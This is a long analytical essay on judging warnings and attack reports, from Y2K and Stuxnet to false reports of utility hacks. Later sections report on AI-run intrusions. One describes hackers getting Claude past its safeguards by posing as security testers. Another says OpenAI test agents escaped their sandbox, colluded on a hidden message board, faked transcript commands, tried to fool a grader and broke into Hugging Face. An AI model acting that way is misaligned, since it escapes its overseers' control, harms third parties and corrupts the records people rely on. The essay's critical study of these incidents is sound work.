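*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, concludes that the effort was justified and the spending necessary. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the World Bank funded under United Nations auspices, went further, writing in its final report that Y2K would have seriously disrupted vital financial, business, health and government services without the repairs.

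The best evidence for this view comes from engineers who tested systems by setting their clocks forward. Thomas gives several examples. When a Swedish nuclear utility tried it in 1998, the reactor's computers did not recognise the date and shut the reactor down. At a Chrysler car plant, the security system would not let anybody in or out. Britain's Ministry of Defence found a fault that would have stopped its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles from firing. These tests come close to the missing comparison because they show what particular systems would have done if left unrepaired. They also suggest limits to the harm. The reactor shut down, which is the safe response to a computer failure, and Chrysler could presumably have got its gates open.

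People remember striking failures, so failure rates are more useful than examples. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers. About 83 used dates, and 4% of those, or roughly three, had a date fault. British research from 1997 put the failure rate of embedded systems in compliance tests at around 5%. According to the Senate Special Committee, analysts in late 1998 and early 1999 projected that 2–3% of embedded chips would fail, but tests in the last quarter of 1999 suggested a rate of 0.001%. Thomas cites a contemporary estimate of 7 billion embedded systems worldwide. If the chip rates applied to all of them, there would be 140 million failures at 2% and 70,000 at 0.001%.

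A report with "Crisis Averted" in its title contains some of the best evidence that people had overestimated the danger from embedded systems, by a factor of at least 2,000. Even when these systems did fail, they often only displayed or recorded the wrong date. The International Y2K Cooperation Center complained that too few people had asked "So what?" when they heard that a system was not ready.

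Whether somebody inflated the threat still depends on when they spoke. An official who quoted 2% early in 1999 was repeating a current projection, but by that December the same official would have been ignoring better evidence. Some official forecasts had come down by then. Brown and Campbell expected at most a passing effect on American economic growth, nine days after Taskforce 2000 warned travellers against going to Italy.

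### Testing the replies

On the morning of January 1, Koskinen said he was "pleasantly surprised" by the lack of problems worldwide. "We expected we'd see more problems," he told reporters, according to Nextgov's *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says*. The Senate Special Committee was also surprised by the results abroad and offered four explanations:

- Outsiders had known little about how computerised or how prepared other countries were.
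- They had underestimated how many repairs those countries made in the last two months of 1999.
- They had underestimated how far multinational companies pushed their host countries to prepare.
- Backup plans worked better than expected, as staff switched to manual operation or stood by to fix faults.

All four are plausible, but the committee produced them after its expectations had proved wrong, so they deserve less weight than predictions made in advance. The last one also supports much of Quiggin's argument, because keeping extra staff to repair what breaks is a form of fix on failure.

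Other defenders of the repairs argued that the unprepared countries depended less on computers. Quiggin calls this absurd for Italy and adds that the worst problems should have come in countries with the oldest machines and programs. He is right about Italy, but the defenders' argument is stronger for poorer countries, where fewer services ran on computers.

A better reply is that late starters used the early starters' work. In 1996, repairing a line of business software cost $1 to $2, and people expected the cost to exceed $4 by 1998. Instead, the International Y2K Cooperation Center reports, automated tools cut it to a few pennies. Early testers had also worked out which equipment was safe, so others did not need to repeat the tests. An article in The Conversation also argues that software patches issued worldwide protected people who had not prepared. Quiggin objects that this contradicts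 the original warnings that somebody had to check vast numbers of individual devices. If waiting worked so well, he asks, why shouldn't Australia have waited? One answer is that somebody has to go first. That justifies early work by manufacturers and a few large countries, but not necessarily by Australia.

Patches could not protect everyone. A manufacturer could fix its product for all its customers, but no foreign company could fix a program that an Italian bank had written for itself. Customers also had to install the patches, and the Senate Special Committee's list of reported glitches includes some who did not. Shops that skipped a free update to their card software charged customers twice. A small trucking firm in Portland lost access to its accounts. Lifts and air conditioning failed in government buildings in Kazakhstan. Although the committee could not verify every report, these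 cases suggest that the fault was real, that patches prevented it, and that going without one usually caused inconvenience rather than disaster.

Italy had also made some repairs. It spent $2.5 billion on Y2K in 1999, according to figures from the market research company IDC that Thomas quotes. That was $97 per telephone line, a rough proxy for the number of computer systems, compared with $195 in the United States and $38 in Venezuela. The true gap between Italy and the United States was probably wider, because the Americans had also spent heavily in earlier years. Still, in the invented example above, if Italy's own repairs and imported patches raised its chance of a quiet night from 20% to 60%, the likelihood ratio would fall from about five to less than two.

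On the same index, Sweden spent $318 and Bulgaria $2. Sweden's figure is hard to reconcile with Quiggin's claim that only English-speaking countries made a large, systematic official response. Bulgaria's supports his case, since the committee's list contains only one problem there, with internet servers. But such lists miss many minor failures. The committee found that 32 countries had reported no incidents to the official international website, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. Even so, under-reporting does not justify the catastrophic forecasts, because a government can hide billing errors but not a week-long blackout.

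Repairing ordinary systems may have had a real benefit. The committee lists malfunctions at more than 15% of French small businesses, against about 5% of private firms in Britain, where the government had campaigned hard. The two figures cover different kinds of firm, so the comparison is only suggestive. Some failures were also serious. In Britain, a pathology computer system began miscalculating women's dates of birth in January 2000, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong test results. Some who were at high risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome were told they needed no further tests. Fixing systems only after they fail depends on somebody noticing the failure, and nobody recognised this one until a health visitor saw an unusual number of babies with the condition.

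The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Quiggin would have repaired critical systems vigorously and left most others until they failed. Even Italy repaired critical systems, so its experience can't show what would have happened to a modern country that didn't repair the main computers at its banks and tax offices. "Averted" is a fair grade where testers found and removed a particular fault, as with the Rapier missile. The late chip tests and how little went wrong in poorly prepared countries suggest that warnings of collapsing power and water supplies were inflated, at least those that people were still repeating at the end of 1999.

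### What the repairs cost

Quiggin thinks most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted. He attributes this partly to managers risking blame for doing too little but not for doing too much. Nobody knows exactly how much was spent.

| Spending | Estimate | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | $8.34 billion | Office of Management and Budget, cited by the Senate Special Committee |
| United States | About $100 billion | Brown and Campbell |
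| United States | $134 billion | IDC, cited by the Senate Special Committee |
| United States | $150–225 billion | Gartner, cited by the Senate Special Committee |
| World | $200 billion | Koskinen, in Nextgov |
| World | $320 billion | IDC, cited by the Senate Special Committee |
| World | $300–500 billion | Thomas |
| Australia | A$12 billion | Official estimate, cited by Quiggin |

The American estimates differ by a factor of more than two, and so do the global ones. Koskinen and the Senate committee both used the figure of $100 billion, probably from a single estimate. The committee took it from the Commerce Department, and Koskinen's council had requested the Commerce study. The committee attributes the highest global figure, $500 billion, to a Newsweek journalist. Thomas concedes that his range is not well supported by evidence.

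Organisations never agreed on what to count as Y2K spending. Some estimated their costs at a dollar per line of code. Others replaced computers that they would soon have replaced anyway, so not all of that money was wasted. A careful evaluation could have resolved these differences, but Quiggin notes that Australia's official account of its Y2K programme was 17 pages long and did not compare costs with benefits.

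### Scoring Anderson's forecast

In July 1998 Anderson gave representatives of Cambridge University's departments and colleges a forecast with four possible outcomes. The last column below shows how much each adds to his Brier score if the fourth happened.

| Outcome | Forecast | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| Serious national disruption, such as power cuts lasting over 48 hours | 5% | 0.0025 |
| Lesser disruption, such as failures of local utilities in some areas | 15% | 0.0225 |
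| Indirect disruption from business failures abroad | 60% | 0.36 |
| No measurable damage to the economy | 20% | 0.64 |
| Total | 100% | 1.025 |

Somebody who knew nothing and gave each outcome 25% would have scored 0.75. Lower is better, so Anderson did worse than equal odds.

That grade depends on choosing the fourth outcome. If the third had happened, he would have scored an excellent 0.225. He had said failures abroad would most likely affect Cambridge by ending the stock market boom, and technology shares did begin to crash in March 2000. The fourth outcome is still the fairer choice, because there is little sign that foreign computer failures caused the crash. The calculation also treats the outcomes as mutually exclusive, although local utilities and foreign suppliers could have failed together.

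The Brier score also ignores how far apart the outcomes are. An alarmist who had swapted two of Anderson's numbers, giving 60% to national disruption and 5% to trouble from abroad, would also have scored 1.025. A ranked version of the score corrects this by comparing running totals, here taken from the worst outcome to the mildest. Anderson gave 5% to the worst outcome, 20% to the worst two and 80% to the worst three. None of those three happened, so his ranked score is 0.05² + 0.20² + 0.80² = 0.68. Someone who knew nothing and gave equal odds would have done worse, at 0.88, and the alarmist far worse, at 1.56.

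Scoring Anderson's forecast against the outcome cannot separate his judgement of the fault from his judgement of the repairs, because he was forecasting what would happen after another 18 months of work. His own seminar encouraged some of that work, and a warning can become less accurate when it persuades people to act. One forecast is also too few to judge his calibration, and he described the 5% as only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

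### What Cambridge found

Anderson then had a chance to examine real systems. Cambridge asked its departments to list their equipment, identify what was critical, and either test it or ask the supplier. The university had about 7,000 staff, and its activities ranged from treating patients to running particle accelerators and student accommodation. The results came back early in 1999. Most systems were fine, and Anderson sorted the faulty ones into five groups:

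- Systems, mostly personal computers, that would work once somebody reset the date in January.
- Systems whose faults did not matter to their users, such as a heart monitor that would put the wrong date on its tapes.
- Instruments that researchers had built themselves, where a late repair would inconvenience only them.
- Systems that needed a software patch and had received one in time, including all the affected major equipment, such as scanners.
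- Systems that nobody could patch, so the university replaced them. These included several radiation counters, two door-access systems and three burglar alarms.

None of the faults in the last group would have caused a catastrophe. If an electronic door system failed, somebody could fit an ordinary lock in half an hour. The most worrying problem was in accounting, where a late replacement project left several departments with software that could not handle the year 2000. They could run two copies of the old system for a while or, at worst, go back to paper. The survey contained errors, but most of them exaggerated the problem. One department asked for a new microwave oven, and some asked to replace computers of a kind that others planned only to reset.

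Anderson concluded that the university would not have been much worse off if it had done nothing. That conclusion applies to one customer doing nothing while manufacturers kept issuing patches, not to a case where the manufacturers did nothing as well. The patched scanners are evidence that the manufacturers' work mattered. We also can't learn much about power grids or large banks from a university survey.

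On December 11, 1999, Anderson wrote that the British government's fears for small and medium-sized firms were mostly groundless. The survey had changed his mind, and he was also reassured that earlier dates on which experts had predicted trouble had passed quietly. He still thought a large company might collapse, and he expected some major industrial plant failures around the world, which did not happen. Early in 1999 he had also feared a rush to stockpile medicines such as insulin, but by December he thought it was too late for one to start. He gave no new percentages, so we can't calculate a Brier score for his second forecast.

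Readers could still check his claims. In 1998 he named separate outcomes and gave each a probability, with a deadline fixed by the calendar. In 1999 he described the equipment, what would go wrong with it and what people could do instead, so another university could repeat the survey and compare results. He published before the event, explained why he had changed his mind and listed what still worried him.

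Most of the information available to the public was much less useful. Many organisations refused to share their findings, and suppliers sent carefully worded letters that guaranteed nothing. Britain's Medical Devices Agency declined to run a shared database because it could not verify the information, so hundreds of hospitals wrote to the same manufacturers. Journalists had covered Anderson's earlier warnings heavily but found his reassurance boring. In 1996, partly because he feared unrest, he had bought a secluded house with a wood stove and a well, but by December 1999 the well had broken and he wasn't sure he could be bothered to fix it.

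## Checking a report that an attack happened: from Stuxnet to AI-run intrusions

People who warn about future attacks usually point to past ones, as Panetta pointed to Shamoon. A report of a past attack should be easier to check than a forecast, because the logs, the victims and any broken equipment already exist. But several well-known reports were wrong, and others were right about the attack but wrong about its size. Four questions help to sort them, asked in this order:

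1. Did an intrusion occur? The evidence is in system logs, in any software the attackers left behind and in the victim's own account.
2. Who did it? Investigators compare the tools, servers and choice of targets with earlier cases. Sometimes the culprit owns up.
3. What did it cause? Somebody has to link the intruder's actions to the damage, which takes more than showing that both happened.
4. Would the harm have happened anyway? Equipment breaks on its own, and a skilled attacker who lacks one tool can often use another.

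Each answer depends on the answer to the previous question. A headline such as "Russian hackers destroyed a water pump" combines answers to the first three. If each has an 80% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are right, the chance that all three are right is 0.8³, or about 51%.

### A water pump in Illinois

Many newspapers printed something close to that headline in November 2011. On November 10, an intelligence centre run by the Illinois State Police had circulated a note titled "Public Water District Cyber Intrusion". It alleged that someone using a Russian internet address had broken into the control system of a small water district near Springfield and switched it on and off until a pump burned out. Joe Weiss, a consultant on industrial control systems, obtained the note and described it to reporters, who presented the alleged attack as the first time a hacker had destroyed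 American infrastructure.

Zetter (2011), in *Comedy of Errors Led to False 'Water-Pump Hack' Report*, traced the report to a legitimate login from Russia. In June, someone at the water district had phoned Jim Mimlitz, whose company had helped set up the control system, and asked him to look at some data. Mimlitz was on a family holiday in Russia and logged in from there without mentioning where he was. When the pump failed in November, a repairman went through the logs and noticed the Russian address beside Mimlitz's username. Whoever wrote the note assumed that a hacker had stolen Mimlitz's password. Nobody asked Mimlitz, who told Zetter he "could have straightened it up with just one phone call."

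The note also failed on the third question. Even if the June login had been hostile, the note had no evidence connecting it to a breakdown five months later. The logs did not show anybody switching the control system on and off, and Mimlitz said they pointed to an ordinary electrical or mechanical fault. The note also cited two or three months of "glitches" in the district's remote access system, a familiar problem that looked like corroboration once people believed in a hacker. Mimlitz blamed the glitches on an old computer that another contractor had modified badly.

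The correction took 13 days. ICS-CERT, the federal team that investigated computer incidents at industrial plants, heard about the note on November 16 and sent people to the site. The Department of Homeland Security rejected the story on November 22, according to Krebs on Security's *DHS Blasts Reports of Illinois Water Station Hack* (2011). The next day, ICS-CERT announced in its *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011) that it and the FBI had found no evidence of an intrusion and no malicious traffic from Russia.

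In this case, "no evidence of an intrusion" meant that investigators had looked in the right place and found nothing. A senior official quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Illinois utility targeted by cybersaboteurs* said that the logs were detailed enough to rule an intrusion out, which is often not true of utilities. With poor logs, the same statement from the same agency would have been much weaker evidence, because an intrusion could have happened without being recorded.

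No agency accepted the blame. The Illinois State Police told Zetter that the centre had only distributed a document that federal agencies had helped to compile. Homeland Security replied that its own report would have needed approval from six offices. The centre's internal review was mainly about how Weiss had obtained the note.

### A laptop in Vermont

On December 29, 2016, the US government published a list of indicators of compromise from Grizzly Steppe, its name for the Russian operation against the Democratic Party. Indicators of compromise are technical traces of an intrusion, such as addresses and file fingerprints, that others can look for. Burlington Electric, the city utility of Burlington, Vermont, loaded the published indicators into its scanning system. The next morning an employee checked his Yahoo email, and the system flagged a connection to one of the listed addresses. The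 utility took the computer off its network and told the federal authorities, as its general manager, Neil Lunderville, explained to Hackett (2017) in *Hear the 'Hacked' Vermont Utility Manager In His Own Words*.

That evening the Washington Post reported that Russian hackers had penetrated the US electricity grid through a utility in Vermont. The story was plausible because hackers had cut off part of Kyiv's power less than two weeks earlier. But the Post's sources were anonymous federal officials who had talked before anybody had properly examined the laptop. Lunderville said the newspaper did not confirm the story with the utility, although only two utilities served the area. Burlington Electric could have told the Post that the laptop was not connected to the systems that control the grid.

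On the second question, the Post and its sources also failed to check how often the listed address turned up in innocent traffic. The Post's follow-up, which The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *Vermont utility apparently not a target of Russian hacking*, reported that at least 30% of the addresses on the government's list were in common use, including those of servers run by Amazon and Yahoo. The list included a warning that some of the traffic might be legitimate.

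Such an alert can prove little on its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 utilities scan for the addresses and Russian hackers are inside five of them. All five get an alert, but so do 10% of the other 995, because their staff visit popular websites. That makes about 105 alerts, of which five are real, so a utility with an alert has about a 5% chance of having Russian hackers. An alert is 10 times as likely at a hacked utility as at any other (100% versus 10%), which is a likelihood ratio of 10. That is a good reason to unplug a laptop and call the FBI, as Burlington Electric did, but not enough to support a front-page story.

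The Post corrected its error about the grid faster than its error about Russia. It revised the grid claim the same evening, after Burlington Electric issued a statement. It added an editor's note retracting the claim a day after publication, according to Seven Days' *Morning Read* (2017). It didn't correct the attribution to Russia until a follow-up story three days after the original. The editor's note still described the laptop as hacked. Investigators did find a criminal software package called Neutrino on it, but the package appeared unrelated to Grizzly Steppe. So the answer to the first question may still have been yes, with an ordinary criminal responsible.

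Burlington Electric added to the confusion. It first announced that it had detected code linked to Grizzly Steppe and then, over the weekend, spoke only of "suspicious Internet traffic". Vermont's senior senator, Patrick Leahy, had meanwhile condemned Russian hackers for trying to get into utilities to shut down the grid in midwinter. VTDigger reported that he retreated the following Wednesday in a statement that did not mention Russia.

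False alarms like this can also make later reports less reliable, because a company that sees its private report in a newspaper may not file another, as some officials feared. Lunderville told Hackett that Burlington Electric would keep sharing information, though he was disappointed that somebody in government had misread and leaked its report.

### Stuxnet and the centrifuges at Natanz

Nobody seriously doubts that Stuxnet existed, because researchers around the world took copies apart after VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian security company, found the program in June 2010. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), published by the security company Symantec, was the fullest early analysis, and anybody with a copy of the program and enough skill could check it. Stuxnet spread to tens of thousands of computers but did damage only where it found a particular arrangement of industrial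 equipment. There it changed the speed of the machinery while showing the operators normal readings. The arrangement matched Natanz, the Iranian plant that enriched uranium in thousands of centrifuges, which are fast-spinning cylinders. One part of the code dealt with machines in groups of 164, the same size as the groups of centrifuges at Natanz.

The evidence about who wrote Stuxnet is weaker but still good. In June 2012 the New York Times journalist David Sanger reported, citing unnamed officials, that the United States and Israel had built it together. Neither government has formally acknowledged this, but the program's cost and target fit his account well.

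The third question is much more disputed, because no independent investigator has published an examination of the broken machines. The best evidence comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors regularly counted the centrifuges at Natanz. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) used those counts to estimate that Iran had replaced about 1,000 of nearly 9,000 installed centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. They considered Stuxnet a reasonable but unproven explanation. Zetter's *Countdown to Zero Day* (2014) gives a range of 1,000 to 2,000 over a few months. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, said in November 2010 that hostile software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges.

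Iran's centrifuges also broke without sabotage. Zetter reports that the plant would normally have replaced about 800 a year, or roughly 270 in four months. If Iran replaced 1,000 in that time, Stuxnet could account for about 730 of them.

How much Stuxnet delayed Iran is disputed. Sanger reported that Obama administration officials put the setback at 18 months to two years, and that other experts were sceptical. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, called the evidence of damage circumstantial and inconclusive, and pointed out that Iran's capacity to enrich uranium had grown during the period when Stuxnet was supposedly wrecking it. She judged the 2009 version of Stuxnet to be neither very effective nor well timed. It may even have helped Iran on balance, because its discovery taught the Iranians to protect their plants better.

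Capacity might have risen faster without Stuxnet, so Barzashka's point that it rose does not rule out a delay. The inspectors' counts allow a rough estimate of that delay. Iran was running about 4,900 centrifuges at Natanz in May 2009, an average of about 4,000 over the 15 months from that August, and about 4,800 in November 2010. If it would otherwise have kept 4,900 running, it lost 900 × 15 = 13,500 machine-months, which 4,900 machines could make up in just under three months. If it would instead have switched on all of the roughly 8,500 centrifuges it had installed, the loss comes to about eight months. Even that figure, which assumes Stuxnet was responsible for every idle machine, is well short of the official estimate. The officials may have had better information, or may have counted harm that these figures don't capture, such as engineers losing months looking for a nonexistent fault.

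Lindsay (2013) was more interested in what the operation implied about cyber weapons in general. In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* he accepted that Stuxnet had disrupted enrichment, at least for a while. But he thought only a rich state could have afforded the attack, which took years of preparation, detailed intelligence about one plant and expert knowledge of its machinery. The attackers also had to hold back to avoid discovery, and the effect was modest even though their opponent was weaker. Lindsay concluded that Stuxnet showed nearly the opposite of what many people had taken it to prove, which was that weak states and small groups could now cripple strong states cheaply and anonymously.

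Lindsay's argument is more robust than Barzashka's because it holds whether Stuxnet broke 500 centrifuges or 2,000. But one operation is weak evidence for a claim about all cyber weapons, and NotPetya later did far more damage with far less precision. Lindsay's argument also depends on skilled labour staying scarce.

### Anthropic's report of AI-run espionage

On November 13, 2025, Anthropic announced that hackers had used its Claude model for most of the skilled work in a spying campaign. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected that September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The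 hackers got round the model's safeguards by pretending to be doing defensive security tests. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means three to five, the hackers got into about 10% to 17% of their targets.

The figure most people remember is that the AI did 80–90% of the work. In the full report, this is a share of the "tactical" work, which excludes choosing the targets. In a shorter post under the same title, Anthropic made the larger claim that the AI did 80–90% of "the campaign", and added that humans stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points per campaign.

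Anthropic did not publish the calculation behind the figure, but two examples in the full report suggest what it might mean. In one, Claude spends one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human operator spends two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spends two to six hours going through a database, and the human spends five to 20 minutes approving what to steal. In both examples, the AI accounts for between 86% and 99% of the time spent. The humans had a much larger share of the decisions, since they picked every victim and approved each major escalation. The report's description of a cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention" is therefore fair about how the time was divided but misleading about who made the decisions.

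Anthropic also argued that the speed of the operation proved that the AI was working by itself. The post originally gave the speed as thousands of requests per second, but Anthropic corrected this the next day to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. That is still too fast for a person typing, so it still indicates that a machine was sending the requests. But a simple script can also send requests that fast, so the speed doesn't show how much judgement the AI exercised between them.

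Anthropic was well placed to know whether intrusions had occurred, because it could read what the hackers asked Claude to do and what Claude did. Outsiders had much less evidence. Anthropic's report named no victims and contained no indicators of compromise, which security companies routinely include in such reports. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont was among those who complained about this. The report gave no reason for the omission. Anthropic wrote that it had notified the authorities and industry partners and had shared information with affected organisations, so some people outside the company may have been able to check its account privately.

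The missing indicators matter somewhat less than the critics suggested. The hackers relied mostly on standard open-source tools, so fingerprints of those tools would also have matched many innocent security testers and caused more false alarms like the one in Vermont. The addresses of the hackers' servers, with dates, would have been more useful, because another AI company could have searched its own records for them.

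The attribution to China is harder to assess because Anthropic stated it with "high confidence" but published none of the evidence. Readers can only decide how far to trust the company. Anthropic also described stolen passwords and extracted data only in general terms, without indicating how serious any of the losses were.

The report offers very little on the fourth question. A well-funded state group with ordinary tools could probably have broken into a few of 30 organisations without AI. Volt Typhoon did something similar for years. The evidence supports the claim that Claude saved the hackers a lot of labour, which matters if they use the time saved to attack more targets. Anthropic went further and wrote that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out attacks on this scale. The operation is weak evidence for that forecast, because a well-resourced and professionally coordinated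 group ran it.

Anthropic also reported some evidence against the more dramatic reading. Claude often overstated its findings, claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work and presenting public information as a discovery. The hackers had to check all of its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that somebody had broken into its systems. Four days later OpenAI told Hugging Face that the intruders were OpenAI's own AI agents, and on July 21 OpenAI said so publicly.

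The agents had been taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to attack a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability, and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. The agents escaped that environment, then used login credentials that people had left exposed on the internet and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to work their way into those systems. OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the incident that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server processes, gained the equivalent of administrator control over one cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

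The answers to the first two questions are about as firm as such answers get. The victim reported the intrusion before it heard from OpenAI, and OpenAI then made an embarrassing admission. OpenAI also had the agents' own records of their actions, but it had been slow to look. Its staff had investigated alerts about agents in the same test on June 27 and decided they did not need to stop the test. On July 5 they found that agents had taken over an internal software service. They took the service offline, but testing resumed on July 7. OpenAI did not detect the suspicious activity that led it to the intrusion until July 19, three days after Hugging Face's public announcement.

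The early accounts still contained errors. Hugging Face at first gave the impression that the agents had hacked Modal, a cloud computing company. It later clarified that they had used an unsecured service run by one of Modal's customers (Fortune, 2026). A more important error made the incident look smaller than it was. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that people had previously believed one or two agents were responsible.

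The figure of 700 comes from outside investigators. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a non-profit evaluator, and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to study how the agents had behaved. They published their report as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, instead of the two days first planned. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' step-by-step reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

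They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had been communicating through an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had started with an impossible task, because an estimated 30–40% of ExploitGym's programs cannot be attacked through the specified flaw. Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the hidden strings without attacking anything. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never switched that check on, so the agents could have passed by submitting the strings.

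Wijk and colleagues read the agents' reasoning and found that stealing answers to the test was a lesser aim, which changed the accepted account of the motive. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* had described the agents as stealing solutions, as OpenAI had. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and most joined in anyway. Of 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part, some perhaps only briefly.

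The investigators could not run experiments on the unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded how far the agents had got into any systems, how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own inquiry had worked, how training had produced the behaviour and whether it was part of a wider pattern. The agreement also ended on July 13, although agents later compromised more of OpenAI's own systems. The figures for the damage at Hugging Face therefore come from OpenAI, which hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its findings.

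Some of the records were also unreliable. The agents had learned to make a transcript show one command while they ran another, and at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained such fakes. The fakes the investigators found were all small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. The investigators also checked how complete their records were by trying to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to transcripts. They concluded that the records covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, though with a sample that small, the figure could easily be off by six percentage points either way.

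A larger worry is that the investigators delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also supplied about 5% of the attackers. They did so because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. The model made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had. The central findings probably don't depend on its judgement, since the messages and commands exist regardless of how the model interpreted them. The account of the agents' motives is more vulnerable to such errors.

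OpenAI could also remove any non-public information before publication. The investigators wrote that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admitted that their drafting had been influenced by the worry that harsh treatment would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, though they stood by their conclusions. An air accident investigator would not accept these terms. But without the investigation, the public would have had only OpenAI's account, which was much less complete on the number of agents and their motives.

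### What happened to the doubts about AI intruders

When Anthropic published its report in 2025, many security professionals doubted that AI agents could run an intrusion with so little human help. Dan Tentler, who runs a security company, told Ars Technica that he refused to believe attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. Such doubt was reasonable at the time because the report rested largely on Anthropic's word, and Anthropic itself had described a model that made up passwords.

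The Hugging Face intrusion shows that this doubt is wrong as a general claim. No human picked the target or approved any of the steps, and no human at OpenAI knew the attack was happening. The agents got into a real company's live systems. Fabricated results did not stop them, perhaps because they checked each other's work. Hundreds of agents switched to the attack only after a second agent had reproduced the first one's method of extracting data and posted the result.

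Some narrower doubts remain. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and it ran without the safeguards used on public models. Wijk and colleagues thought the normal filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but they did not test this. OpenAI had also launched tens of thousands of agents, more than most criminals could afford to run. Hugging Face noticed the agents and cut them off on July 13, about two days after they first ran code on its servers.

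The intrusion also doesn't confirm Anthropic's earlier report. What a model could do in July 2026 is little evidence of what an older one did in September 2025, and no evidence of whether the people directing the older one worked for China. Anthropic also claimed less autonomy than was reported in this intrusion, since the hackers it described chose the targets and approved the main steps. Its claim is easier to believe now than it was in 2025, but the evidence for the 80–90% figure is no better.

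The two cases differ on whether the harm would have happened anyway. A Chinese intelligence service that lost access to Claude would presumably have kept spying by other means. A human criminal could also have found the exposed credentials and attacked Hugging Face, but nobody is known to have been trying. That attack happened because OpenAI gave a very persistent model impossible tasks and a route to the internet that OpenAI thought it had closed.

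## Checking a headline number: cybercrime losses and attack shares

Investigators found out what had happened at the Illinois water district by reading one set of logs and phoning one contractor. Nobody can check a worldwide total that way, because nobody has examined most of the incidents behind it. Two such numbers started from real data and were widely repeated: an estimate that cybercrime cost businesses $1 trillion a year, and a finding that AI was behind 80% of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up a victim's files and demand payment.

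### The trillion-dollar press release

In 2008 the security software company McAfee commissioned a study of data theft. A marketing firm surveyed about 1,000 technology executives around the world, and researchers at Purdue University analysed the answers and helped write the report. It put the average company's loss of intellectual property that year at $4.6 million. McAfee published the report in January 2009 with a press release announcing that businesses had lost more than $1 trillion, a number that was not in the report.

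Maass and Rajagopalan (2012) traced McAfee's $1 trillion estimate of cybercrime losses for the non-profit news organisation ProPublica. McAfee told them that some of its technology, marketing and sales staff had multiplied the average loss per company, $4.6 million, by the number of similar companies in the countries surveyed. Dividing $1 trillion by $4.6 million gives about 217,000 companies. Since the average came from about 1,000 executives, every dollar one of them reported added roughly $217 to the total.

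The Purdue researchers disowned the trillion-dollar figure. Eugene Spafford, who led them, was "really kind of appalled". His colleague Jackie Rees Ulmer recalled objecting when she saw a draft of the press release, but McAfee said Purdue never told it that the data could not support the figure. Ross Anderson, the Cambridge researcher who had forecast the effects of Y2K, was listed as a contributor to the report but learned of the figure only when McAfee announced it. He called the figure's intellectual quality "below abysmal".

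The estimate also treated the value of stolen information as money lost. But a company whose blueprint is copied still has the blueprint, and the thief may never manage to build a competing product from it.

Officials used the number anyway. President Obama cited it in a speech in May 2009, though he said "up to" $1 trillion where McAfee had said "more than". The White House policy review behind the speech cited the press release as its source. Melissa Hathaway, who ran the review, told ProPublica that she had trusted the figure because it seemed to come from Purdue, and that she later mostly stopped using it. In July 2012 General Keith Alexander, who led both the National Security Agency and Cyber Command, repeated it while urging Congress to pass cybersecurity legislation. The main sponsors of the Cybersecurity Act of 2012, the bill Panetta asked for that October, had also used it.

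Alexander also said that intellectual property theft cost American companies $250 billion a year, and credited the security company Symantec. Maass and Rajagopalan could not find the figure's original source. Symantec had taken it from a paper that cited a 2003 speech by the FBI's director. The FBI said it had not developed the number and referred the reporters to a Justice Department document, which cited the US Trade Representative. That office called it an industry figure and referred to a Chamber of Commerce paper, which cited the FBI.

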